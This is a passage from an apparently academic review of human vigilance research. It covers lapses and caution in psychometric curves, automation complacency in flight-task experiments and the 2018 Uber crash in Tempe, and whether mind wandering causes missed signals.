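A better method is to vary how strong the signals are. A *psychometric curve*, which is usually S-shaped, shows how often people report a signal at each strength. If people become more cautious, the whole curve shifts toward stronger signals. If they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. If they have more lapses, its top drops, because they sometimes miss even the strongest signals.

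Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, express the same idea as an equation. In slightly different notation, the chance that someone reports a signal is

(1 − L) × Φ((x − c) / s) + L × g

Here L is the chance of a lapse, x the strength of the evidence, c the threshold, s the noise in the person's judgement, and g the chance that they respond during a lapse. Φ uses the normal curve to turn the distance from the threshold into a probability. When L = 0.18, x = 2, c = 1, s = 1 and g = 0, the equation gives the absent operator's 69 percent.

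McCarley and Yamani first applied such curves to the vigilance decrement in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They compared the first and last parts of a visual vigilance task done by 99 young adults and found all three changes: people became more cautious, lost sensitivity and lapsed more often.

Later studies mostly failed to find the loss of sensitivity. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran two online experiments with 102 and 192 people, who judged whether two marks were more than a certain distance apart. Between the first and last four minutes, people became more cautious, lapsed more, and were less likely to respond during a lapse. The data did not settle whether sensitivity had changed. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, with 356 people and much the same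 task, found decisive evidence that it had not, even with moving visual noise and 40 displays a minute, conditions under which a loss should be most likely according to depletion theory. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reached a similar conclusion in a preregistered replication.

These studies come from an overlapping group of researchers, so a result from another laboratory is valuable. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (2023), a commentary on McCarley and Yamani's work, reanalyzed data from 553 people who had watched rows of arrows for one that was out of line. An earlier analysis of data from this task had found that sensitivity fell. The reanalysis, which used psychometric curves, found that people became more cautious and had more lapses, but their sensitivity did not reliably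 change. The commentary suggests that McCarley and Yamani's volunteers lost sensitivity because their memory of the standard had faded, not because their perception had worsened. That would preserve a small part of Parasuraman's theory, for tasks in which people must remember what normal looks like.

Gyles and colleagues then tried a task closer to office work, asking 180 people to imagine they were guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, four three-digit numbers appeared, and people pressed a key if the numbers seemed to come from malicious activity, as a fifth of the sets did. Malicious activity produced higher numbers on average, but its range overlapped with that of normal activity. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5 to 7 percent. People did not become more cautious, perhaps because the instructions had given them a fixed number, 500, to compare the numbers with.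 They became slightly better at judging the numbers, possibly through practice. These changes were so small that detection hardly fell.

Gyles and colleagues conclude that depletion theory does not fit these results. People rated their mental effort at about 80 out of 100 on average, so they found the task demanding, but they did not become less able to do it. However, the task lasted only 12 minutes and malicious activity was common. In a study by Claypoole and colleagues, people judged pairs of digits, with signals on 2 percent of trials or fewer, and their hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. A supervisor waiting for a rare fault may be more like the people in Claypoole's study.

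The curves are also a problem for resource control. If attention gradually shifted to daydreams, people should become gradually less sensitive. An increase in complete lapses fits better with people switching between attending to the task and not attending to it at all. This matters for the decoupling hypothesis, because Dias Da Silva-van Riel and Postma argued that decoupling comes in degrees. Partial decoupling might well occur, but if it became much more common during a watch, the curves should have become less steep. However, the models assume that a person is either attentive or completely inattentive, which Gyles and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation.

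The curves also don't show whether people were daydreaming during a lapse. Gyles and colleagues note that their average lapse rate of about 6 percent is close to the share of thought probes at which people in an earlier study said they were off task. The similarity hints at a link, but the two studies tested different people on different tasks.

Even if mind wandering caused every lapse, lapses would explain only part of the decline. Gyles and colleagues, reviewing the earlier curve studies, attribute most of the fall in detection to greater caution. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. People judged whether each image in a stream stayed on the screen for a short or a long time, and one image in ten was long. They had to press a key for every image,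 so a missed response was not counted as "short". Over time, people responded "long" less often to both long and short images, and their sensitivity did not change significantly. They also skipped more images, but this did not account for the greater caution. The design cannot rule out that some people's minds wandered while they kept pressing "short" out of habit.

Some recent experiments still find a large fall in sensitivity. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by more than one standard deviation over 18 minutes among people who received no feedback. But the researchers used the standard measure, which also falls when people lapse, as it did for the absent operator, so either depletion or lapses could have caused the drop.

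### Making the task harder or easier

Researchers can also test the accounts by changing how hard a task is. A harder task should make people's performance decline faster if watching drains them, but should keep them engaged if the trouble is monotony.

In 1984 Warm, a leading depletion theorist, and his colleagues found evidence against the depletion theory. They showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the signal was a pair that differed by no more than one, but gradually improved when the two digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers could not reproduce the improvement, and See and colleagues' analysis suggested that it occurs only under very particular conditions.

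Luna and colleagues used the arrow task to compare three levels of demand. One group only looked for the misplaced arrow, a second also had to stop an occasional countdown, and a third did both and reported which way the middle arrow pointed. All three groups saw the same displays. Detection of the misplaced arrow fell over time in the groups with one task and with three, but not in the group with two, which may mean that a moderate load is best.

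Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, could not replicate this. They tested 120 people on either one or two tasks. Half received weak electrical stimulation of the brain and half received a sham version. In the sham condition, detection fell about equally whether people did one task or two. It fell more steeply among people from the team's earlier studies who had done all three tasks.

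The steeper decline fits depletion, but people had not been randomly assigned to the three-task condition, and they were already detecting fewer signals in the first block (82 percent, compared with 94 and 96 percent in the other conditions). Their sensitivity, measured by an index called A′, also seemed to fall, but simulations described in *The vigilance decrement* show that A′ can fall when people only become more cautious about reporting signals. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that one or two tasks left people enough spare attention to daydream until their control weakened, as resource-control theory proposes, but they did not use thought probes and so could not check this.

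Changing the load on working memory is a more direct test of Helton and Russell's version of depletion. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to compare two lines either with each other or with a length they had to remember. The researchers had used pilot tests to make the two tasks equally hard perceptually. They expected a steeper decline when people had to use memory, but overall accuracy fell from 91 to about 89 percent after the first quarter, with no significant difference between the tasks. False alarms were more common in the task without a memory load. This is evidence against a simple link between memory load and decline, though the sample was small and the researchers did not analyze misses separately. Earlier experiments they cite did find steeper declines when people had to use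 spatial working memory.

The opportunity-cost account makes its clearest prediction about people doing two tasks at once. If they shift attention to whichever task seems more worthwhile, performance on that task should improve or hold steady while performance on the other gets worse. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people respond to targets while also doing a tracking task in a driving simulator. The timing of the decline differed between measures and depended on how quickly the targets came. Rann and Almor see support for overload, underload and opportunity costs. All three may operate, but results that fit every account do little to help choose between them.

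Looking at motivation may be a better way to tell opportunity costs from depletion, because higher stakes make watching more worthwhile without making it less tiring. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study of people reading mammograms, whose sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time. But reading mammograms is very different from watching a clock, so the high stakes may not be why their sensitivity held steady. In laboratory vigilance tasks, rewards improve performance only briefly. Opportunity costs can explain the improvement, but its short duration looks more like depletion. Some researchers combine the two explanations by proposing that people keep some of a limited mental resource in reserve and use it only when the task seems worth the effort.

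## The view that people check less because the system seldom fails

Supervisors may also put in less effort because the machine seems to work well without them. An operator who has seen a controller work correctly for months looks at its gauges less often, and so is less likely to be looking when it fails. On this account, the operator may miss the failure while thinking hard about another part of the plant, without being tired or daydreaming.

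Accident investigators used the word "complacency" before psychologists had tested the idea. In 1976 NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But an investigator who knows that a crew missed a fault can nearly always call the crew complacent. To test the idea properly, researchers had to find out whether a machine's record of reliability changes how well people watch it.

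### Steering, fuel and four meters

Raja Parasuraman, one of the depletion theorists, ran the first such test with his colleagues. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already reported the first experiment in detail.

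In that experiment, 24 adults did three simulated flight tasks in separate windows of one computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the center of its window. They kept the fuel in two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, though the flow rates varied and a pump sometimes stopped for a minute. They also watched four temperature and pressure meters, whose pointers fluctuated around the middle of the scale. A pointer shifted away from the middle 16 times every ten minutes, and each shift counted as a malfunction.

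A computer program did this third task but missed some malfunctions. When it caught one, a red light came on and the program corrected the pointer in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself. The experimenters told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

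For one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) for half of these people and 9 of every 16 (56 percent) for the rest. For the other group, the program switched between those two rates every ten minutes, so the two groups' programs were about equally reliable on average. Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to monitor the unchanging program less well. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and stop questioning it if the device keeps behaving the same way.

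Everyone did four half-hour sessions. In the first ten minutes the groups did not differ significantly. In every ten-minute block after that, people with the changing program caught more of the malfunctions it missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80 percent. The detection rate of people with the constant program stayed low. They could do the task, since both groups had done equally well at it by hand during training. Gouraud and colleagues put the manual detection rate at over 70 percent. During the last 20 minutes, when the program caught no malfunctions, the constant group improved but still missed more than the other group.

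This is good evidence that a machine's record affects how well people watch it. The groups responded equally fast and did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so those who watched the machine better apparently did not neglect their other work.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people watch badly because a machine *seldom* fails. Within the constant group, how well people watched did not differ significantly between a program that missed two malfunctions in ten minutes and one that missed seven. But the experiment had only 24 people across four conditions, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. In 1993, May and colleagues also varied reliability and found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

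Even the better program failed far more often than real equipment does. It failed every five minutes, while Gouraud and colleagues mention operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours of use.

In the second experiment, people only watched the program, with no joystick or fuel to manage. They caught its failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or changing.

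An unchanging program gave these people the same grounds for trust, but they still detected its failures well, so trust alone was not enough to make them miss failures. Constant reliability seems to have that effect only when something else needs attention. The result also seems to conflict with the view that watching itself tires people. Detection on Mackworth's clock fell fastest in the first half hour, but people who watched this program for half an hour at a time did well. The program's failures may have been easier to see, since a pointer that stays off-center for ten seconds is more noticeable than one double jump of a clock hand.

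### One failure in half an hour

Real supervisors may go a whole shift without the system failing. To approximate this, Molloy and Parasuraman had people monitor an automated system that failed only once in a 30-minute session (*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, 1996). They compared a simple monitoring task, a complex one, and the complex one combined with other tasks.

People with several tasks were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten. People who had only the complex monitoring task were equally likely to catch it at either time. This matches the 1993 result and extends it to a system that had worked perfectly until it failed.

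But people with the simple task also did worse late in the session. Competition from other work cannot easily explain this decline, which looks more like the ordinary vigilance decrement. Perhaps the complex display kept people engaged by giving them more to look at.

Even the decline among people with several tasks has two possible explanations. By the twenty-fifth minute, they had worked for longer and had also seen the system run for longer without a fault. Testing people with a failure just after a rest would help separate these explanations, because they would be fresh but would still remember that the system had not failed.

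### Attention that goes to other work

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They explain complacency by how people divide their attention. In the flight task, the circle drifts off within seconds if nobody moves the joystick, while the program usually takes care of the meters, so people look mostly at the circle. The more they trust the program, the less they look at the meters, and they can then miss a pointer moving.

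Parasuraman and Manzey report that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. Both findings make sense if complacency is a habit people learn because skipping a check usually does no harm. Each time a pilot ignored a reliable instrument without harm, the experience would strengthen the habit.

Missed failures measure checking only indirectly, because someone can look straight at a gauge and not notice what it shows. Eye movements are a more direct measure, and Gouraud and colleagues report that they also show operators checking the underlying readings less when automation is on.

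There is less evidence that trust keeps people from looking. Bailey and Scerbo found in 2007 that people who trusted a system more also monitored it less effectively, but poor monitoring could have led to the trust. In the 1993 task, an unnoticed fault vanished after ten seconds, and people got feedback only when they responded correctly. Someone who seldom looked at the meters would have seen few failures and could reasonably have concluded that the system seldom failed.

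This account resembles the opportunity-cost account of the vigilance decrement, which also holds that people move their attention to whatever seems more worthwhile. It differs more from the decoupling hypothesis, in which an operator faces the gauge but takes in little. A complacent operator may take in a great deal, but from the wrong instrument. Unrelated thoughts might draw attention away from the gauge just as a second task does, but whether reliable systems make people's minds wander is a separate question.

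### How much checking is enough

A person can check often enough and still miss a failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people are complacent only if they check less than an optimal observer would, given how often the system fails and how serious a failure would be. They wrote that calling behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may be poor design. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the passage and raises some of the same doubts about the word.

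The optimum is easiest to work out for someone who reviews separate items, such as invoices that a program has filled in. Let p be the chance that an invoice contains a fault, L the loss if the fault gets through, and c the cost of a check. If a check always finds the fault, it is worth making when

p × L > c

If a fault costs 500 and a check costs 1, checking pays when more than one invoice in 500 is faulty. The table shows what happens over 10,000 invoices.

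| Failure rate | Faulty invoices | Cost of checking them all | Loss from checking none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

If 1 invoice in 1,000 has a fault, a supervisor who checks nothing will miss about ten faults and still end up 5,000 ahead of one who checks everything. An investigator who found that nobody had opened one of those ten invoices might well blame complacency. By Moray and Inagaki's standard that would be wrong, because the supervisor had judged the risk correctly. If 1 invoice in 100 had a fault, a supervisor who checked nothing would be complacent by the same standard, and would end up 40,000 behind one who checked everything.

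Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on the cost of a fault as on how often faults occur. If a fault cost a million instead of 500, checking every invoice would save money even at a failure rate of one in 900,000. Supervisors of aircraft and power stations are closer to this case, so a good safety record is a much weaker reason for them to check less.

Checks also miss faults. If a check finds a fault with probability d, it is worth making when p × d × L > c. With one faulty invoice in 100, checks are worth making only if they find more than a fifth of the faults. A reviewer whose mind wanders while reading might find fewer, and extra checks of the same kind would then waste time.

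The failure rate is the hardest quantity to know. A program that gets one invoice in 100 wrong has a 37 percent chance of processing 100 in a row correctly. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 500, a supervisor would have to check about 1,500 invoices and find no faults. A supervisor who stops checking sooner may be relying on a wrong estimate, and will not see the faults that would reveal the error.

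According to Aerossurance, a British railway crew walked back from a work site near Doncaster in 2015 without first having the trains stopped, and nothing happened. From that little evidence, they assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch, and they had a near miss. The whole team agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part.

Aerossurance discusses a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who prefers to ask whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. People who failed to see it have underestimated p. Those who accepted it may know p quite well but care too little about L, or mind the effort of checking too much. The railway crew seem to have underestimated p.

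### The best way to watch the meters

The calculation is harder for someone who watches a live process, because they have to decide how often to look. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out an optimal pattern for the flight task in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* and found that people should look equally often no matter how reliable the automation is.

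A rough calculation, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen, even though it seems to contradict the example of the invoices. Each failure in the flight task lasted ten seconds, so someone who looks at the meters every ten seconds catches every failure and makes 60 looks in ten minutes. The better program failed twice in that time, so looking that often is worthwhile if missing a failure is worse than making 30 looks. Looking every 20 seconds would save 30 looks but miss one failure on average, so it would be the worse choice under the same condition. The worse program failed seven times, so looking every ten seconds is worthwhile if missing a failure is worse than making about nine looks. If missing a failure is worse than making 30 looks, people should therefore look every ten seconds with either program.

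Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from earlier research. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than other people, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less careful as the automation kept working. Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that complacency does not fit the data, which might instead show people slowly learning the task.

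The 1993 experiment raises a similar doubt. The experimenters had told people to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so those who neglected the meters may have been doing roughly what they thought they had been asked to do. But people with the changing program got the same instructions and caught many more failures, with no measurable loss on their other tasks. If checking the meters more often barely affected the other tasks, people with the constant program were checking too little even by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

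This is probably the best argument that the experiment shows real complacency, but the extra looks may have had drawbacks. In a companion experiment with the same three tasks, fuel scores varied so much from person to person that even a sizeable effect was not statistically significant. The extra looks may also have taken effort that none of the scores measured.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

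The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was traveling at 45 miles per hour. Its system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. By the time the system determined a collision was imminent, its design did not allow it to brake hard enough to soften the impact. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, so only the operator could still have prevented the crash.

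A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports from the NTSB's hearing that she looked away from the road for 34 percent of the trip, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. It also reports that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see and avoid the woman.

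The recording shows that the operator was looking away from the road for nearly all of the last few seconds, so she did not fail to take in something in front of her eyes, as the decoupling hypothesis would have it. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue and described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her behavior meets Moray and Inagaki's standard for complacency, because she had to expect failures from a system still under development, and watching the road would have taken very little effort when someone's life was at risk.

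It is less certain that she looked away because she trusted the car. She was on her second lap of an established test route and may have come to rely on the car. But SiliconANGLE (2019) reports that her phone had been streaming a television show, which many people would find more interesting than an empty road at night, whether or not they trusted the car. As in the 1993 experiment, a second activity competed for attention, but she had chosen it herself rather than being assigned it by experimenters.

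Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming operators also applies to this case. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had overseen its operators poorly and had no adequate way to deal with their complacency. The company had removed other protections from a car it knew was imperfect, which made a few seconds of inattention far more dangerous than necessary.

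### Following bad advice

Unlike the driving system in Tempe, many systems advise their operators what to do. A supervisor can then go wrong by accepting the advice, which is called automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey describe two kinds of error that result when such advice is imperfect. Suppose a program warns a control room operator about faulty pumps. If a pump overheats without a warning and the operator does nothing, that is an *omission error*. If the program wrongly reports that a pump is overheating and the operator shuts it down, even though its temperature gauge reads normal, that is a *commission error*.

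To an observer, an omission error looks the same as complacency, because in both cases a fault occurs and nobody responds. Commission errors are easier to tell apart. An operator who shuts down a healthy pump because of what the program reported was paying attention to the program and acted promptly, which a distracted operator would not have done.

Even so, the operator may have shut down the pump without looking at the temperature gauge, and so checked too little, as a complacent operator does. Or they may have read the gauge and believed the program anyway. Researchers used to treat automation bias mainly as an error of judgment, which fits the second case better. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias also involves attention and overlaps with complacency. They report that it affects teams as well as individuals, so a second person in the control room would not necessarily have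 prevented the shutdown.

A programmer who has to approve an AI agent's changes can make the same two mistakes. They can approve a change without opening the file, or they can open it, see something odd and assume the agent is right.

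## Does mind wandering cause missed signals, or only accompany them?

Supervisors who trust a machine may miss a fault because they are attending to other work. But the people who watched Mackworth's clock had no other work and no machine to trust, and they still missed signals. According to mind-wandering theory and resource control theory, off-task thoughts are a large part of the reason. Good evidence shows that people's minds wander more and their performance worsens as a task goes on, but it is much less certain that the wandering causes the decline.

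### How fast off-task thought increases

*Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (Zanesco, Denkova and Jha, 2025) pooled data from 68 research reports. More than 10,000 people had given almost half a million answers to thought probes during tasks that ranged from pressing a key in time with a beat to listening to a lecture. In nearly every group, people reported more off-task thought as the task went on.

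In one of the study's models, the chance that a typical person is off task rises from about 18 percent at the start of a task to 38 percent ten minutes later. In studies that used a scale from 0 (on task) to 100 (off task), the average rating rose from about 21 to 36 over the same period. Both increases slow over time. Medical Xpress' *Our minds drift more as tasks drag on, researchers find* (2024) reports that people are typically thinking about something else at least half the time by the end of a task.

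Zanesco told Medical Xpress that the team found no systematic difference between easy and difficult tasks, but the kind of task did seem to matter. Off-task thought increased more slowly in lectures and reading than in the digit task. It also increased slowly in the two groups that did a clock task, and in the larger one, with 462 people, it rose from about 16 to 25 percent in ten minutes. A group of 42 people who did a task listed only as "vigilance" were off task about a third of the time from the start, with no increase. Only a few groups did the clock and vigilance tasks, but these tasks sound more like a supervisor's work than the digit task does.

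If mind wandering causes people to miss more signals over time, it should increase steadily during the task. But such an increase is weak evidence of causation, because people also get more bored and tired over the same minutes.

### Comparing two slopes

Researchers can look for a closer link by fitting two straight lines to each person's results, one for performance and one for off-task reports. The slopes show how fast each measure changed. If mind wandering causes the decline, people whose off-task reports rise faster should also get worse faster. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* found this pattern in two studies with 730 people in all, including a large group of military service members, who worked for 20 minutes.

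In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 310 undergraduates who did the digit task online for ten minutes. The students had to withhold their response to the digit 3, which appeared 15 times among 295 other digits. At each of 15 probes, they rated their attention from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

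The students' accuracy, measured by the index A′, fell by 6.9 percent between the first third of the task and the last. Their off-task ratings rose by 26 percent, from 1.44 to 1.82, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the scale had run from 0 to 4, the increase would have been 85 percent. Most students said they were mostly on task throughout.

The two slopes correlated at −0.48, so students whose mind wandering ratings rose faster tended to lose more accuracy. Their key presses also became less even, and the slope for this unevenness correlated at 0.38 with the slope for mind wandering. The simulations described earlier showed that A′ is a questionable measure, but Schwartzman and colleagues got consistent results with two other measures of accuracy.

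A correlation between slopes is better evidence than a correlation between averages. People who are careless and distracted from the first minute to the last could create a correlation between averages, but not between slopes, because their accuracy and daydreaming stay constant. A general decline in accuracy and rise in daydreaming across the group would not be enough to correlate the slopes either. The students whose daydreaming increased more would also have to be the ones who tended to lose more accuracy.

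But a third factor could still drive both slopes. Some students probably tired faster than others. If tiredness made them lose accuracy and also made their minds wander, while the wandering itself did no harm, the correlation between the two slopes would be

(accuracy with tiredness) × (mind wandering with tiredness) = −0.7 × 0.7 = −0.49

The figure of 0.7 is invented, but it shows that tiredness or growing boredom could produce almost the whole correlation if either were closely enough related to both slopes. A depletion theorist can therefore accept these results and still hold that daydreaming is a side effect.

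The slopes also don't show whether errors and off-task thoughts occurred at the same moments. A student might daydream through a run of ordinary digits, return to the task, and then press for a 3 out of haste. Even if mind wandering were the cause, the correlation of −0.48 means it would account for only about 23 percent of the variance in how much accuracy students lost. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, since each third of the task contained only five 3s.

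The results do little to distinguish between the theories that give mind wandering a role. Schwartzman and colleagues point out that resource-control and opportunity-cost theories both predict them. *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial that discusses the study, cautiously describes the decline in performance as "accompanied by" more off-task thoughts.

### People who care about the task

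After the task, the students rated their motivation, their interest and the task's difficulty. Mind wandering increased less among those who gave higher ratings on any of the three. More motivated and more interested students also pressed the key more evenly. The difficulty result fits the idea that a demanding task leaves less room for other thoughts, but all the students did the same task at the same difficulty, so the ratings reflect only their impressions of it.

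None of the three ratings was related to how fast A′ fell. This is some evidence against the causal view, because if growing mind wandering lowers accuracy, students whose mind wandering grew less than their classmates' should have kept more of their accuracy. The test may have been too short to show this difference. The ratings are also open to doubt because students gave them last, and a student who had noticed several mistakes might have decided that they had not cared much.

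*Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* also examined people's interest and motivation, and how mindful they were and how often their minds wandered in daily life. Each was related either to how much people's minds wandered overall or to how quickly their mind wandering increased.

Brosowsky, DeGutis and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Wandering, Motivation, and Task Performance Over Time*, argue instead that motivation protects people from the harm mind wandering does. Perhaps a motivated operator daydreams when the plant is quiet and stops when a reading starts to move. In that case, two operators who daydream for the same share of a shift could miss very different numbers of faults.

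### When the error comes first

Head and Helton object in *The troubling science of neurophenomenology* (2018) that a cause has to come before its effect, but people in these studies report their thoughts after performing the task. Asking earlier does not solve the problem, because the question can change what people think and do next.

In their experiments with false feedback and hidden delays, Polychroni and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their reports of whether they had been on task. People who said they had been on task were less confident when the feedback or the delay falsely implied that they had done badly. People therefore seem to lack a clear memory of their recent thoughts and, when unsure, apparently take their performance into account.

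People may not believe false feedback. *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* avoided this problem by getting people to make real mistakes. The 395 students in the analysis spent about three minutes on a version of the digit task in which the digits ran repeatedly from 0 to 9 in order, so they soon knew what to expect. The task ended with a 9 followed by the expected 0 for one randomly chosen group, and by an unexpected 3 for another.

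About 80 percent of the students who got the unexpected 3 wrongly pressed the key, compared with 22 percent when a 3 came in its usual place. Right after the last digit, everyone rated whether they had been thinking about the task (0) or something else (100) while that digit was on the screen. The ratings averaged 49 among students with the unexpected 3 and 40 among those with the expected 0.

The two groups had done the same thing until the last digit, so their minds should have wandered equally. The difference in their answers must be a reaction to that digit. It was small compared with the differences among students, and the data are compatible with anything from under 1 point to 17.5 points. An unexpected 3 brought both a mistake and a surprise, so it is also unclear how much each contributed. Still, the experiment was randomized, so it shows that performance can change what people say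 about their thoughts, whereas the studies of slopes cannot show that mind wandering changes performance.

About 73 percent of the students who pressed by mistake named the last digit correctly, as did about 73 percent of those who held back. So most of those who made the error had seen the 3 well enough to report it, which does not fit with the idea that they had stopped taking in what was on the screen. But the experimenters had produced these errors by setting up a false expectation, which can cause errors without any daydreaming. The errors are therefore a poor guide to why people make mistakes when nobody has misled them.

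The students who made the mistake had also pressed much faster for the digit before it, after 263 milliseconds on average compared with 421. The paper takes this as a sign that errors in the digit task come from a choice to respond quickly. But people could also press fast because they have stopped paying attention, which would support decoupling. In *Catching the wandering mind with real-time triggers*, unusually fast responses went with off-task reports and poorer memory for what had been on the screen.

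### How much this bias can explain

A single unexpected digit shifted ratings by 9 points, more than half the rise of about 15 points over ten minutes of work. If people make more mistakes as a task goes on, and each mistake pushes their next answer toward "off-task", off-task reports would rise even if their thoughts did not change.

But this cannot be the whole explanation. Off-task reports also rise during lectures and reading, when people seldom get an obvious sign that they have made a mistake. And in Schwartzman and colleagues' study, at least eight ordinary digits, or about ten seconds, separated a 3 from the next probe. The students might have remembered a mistake for that long, or concluded from several mistakes that their minds must have wandered, but they were not answering right after a surprising mistake, as the students with the forced error were.

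The memory experiments described earlier are even harder to explain this way. The students in Shelat and colleagues' study answered the probes before the memory test, so they could not yet know how they had done. They may have sensed that they were not taking in a scene, but they had not yet made an error to excuse by saying their minds had wandered.

In *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely*, Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025) defend decoupling with evidence from brain responses. They cite Smallwood and colleagues, who found weaker responses both with mistaken key presses and with off-task reports. The size of the P3 response before the errors also correlated with its size before the reports. Shelat and Giesbrecht take this to mean that the errors and the reports reflect one state of attention, in which the brain processes outside events less.

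People cannot feel the size of their own P3, so they can hardly have based their answers on it. The forced-error paper argues, however, that brain signals can accompany bodily changes that people do notice, such as blinking, eye movements or muscle tremor. Someone who realizes that their eyes have been closing might well say that their mind had wandered. This explanation is possible, but it is less direct than saying that people noticed a mistake, and nobody seems to have tested it.

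The brain responses are good evidence that off-task reports are not just excuses. They do not prove that off-task thoughts cause errors, because drowsiness could weaken people's brain responses, make their minds wander and make them press the wrong key. The possibility of a shared cause seems a bigger problem for the causal view than biased reports, since better probes would not rule it out.

### Words that off-task people noticed

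Head and Helton also tested decoupling directly. They showed people a word just before a trial that measured their performance. After the trial, people reported whether they had been aware of the word, tried to recognize it, and said whether they had been on or off task. If off-task thought draws attention away from the senses, people who said they were off task should have missed the word more often. But neither conscious awareness of the word nor a more indirect measure of awareness was related to what people reported about their thoughts.

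Either the people who reported being off task were still taking in the screen, or some of them had not really been off task. Head and Helton favor the second explanation, that people considered how they had done on the check and adjusted their answers to match. If they are right, the experiment is stronger evidence against the probes than against decoupling, because people who are daydreaming could miss words even if those who report daydreaming do not.

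The result is also weaker evidence against a milder version of the hypothesis, in which decoupling emerges gradually. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian considered this possibility in *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*. Someone whose thoughts have only begun to drift could then still read a word. But the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if people can notice a word, recognize it later and still count as decoupled. Its defenders need to say in advance how far off task people have to be before they miss things.

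### How far to trust the answers

*Bridging the Objective/Subjective Divide* supports using probes. It argues that people are "quite accurate" when asked whether they were on task, citing how well their answers agree with behavioral and physiological measures.

The agreement between people's reports of mind wandering and their performance is weaker evidence for the reports than it used to seem. If people judge their thoughts partly by how well they performed, their reports will match their performance even when the reports are inaccurate. Agreement with brain activity, or with a later memory test, is more convincing.

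Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013), in *How few and far between?*, found more off-task reports when the gaps between probes were longer. Each probe may bring people back to the task, or a longer gap may give them more time to drift. If probes do bring people back, laboratory figures will underestimate mind wandering in a supervisor whom nobody interrupts on a quiet shift. In Schwartzman and colleagues' study, the students took about seven seconds to answer each pair of questions, which may also have given them a short rest.

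Some people may also hide their mind wandering to look attentive. A control room operator who fears for their job might have more reason to do this than a student who takes part for course credit and has little to lose.

People who always hid their mind wandering to the same degree would look more attentive than they are, but their slopes would change little. If people became more candid as they stopped caring about the impression they made, their off-task reports would rise without any change in their thoughts, and the slopes would be misleading.

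The wish to look good can also lead people to over-report mind wandering. The forced-error paper suggests that after an obvious mistake, people may prefer seeming briefly distracted to seeming incompetent. So the same person might deny daydreaming while the watch is going well and claim it after a miss, which would make the link between mind wandering and missed signals look stronger than it is.

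### Changing what people think about

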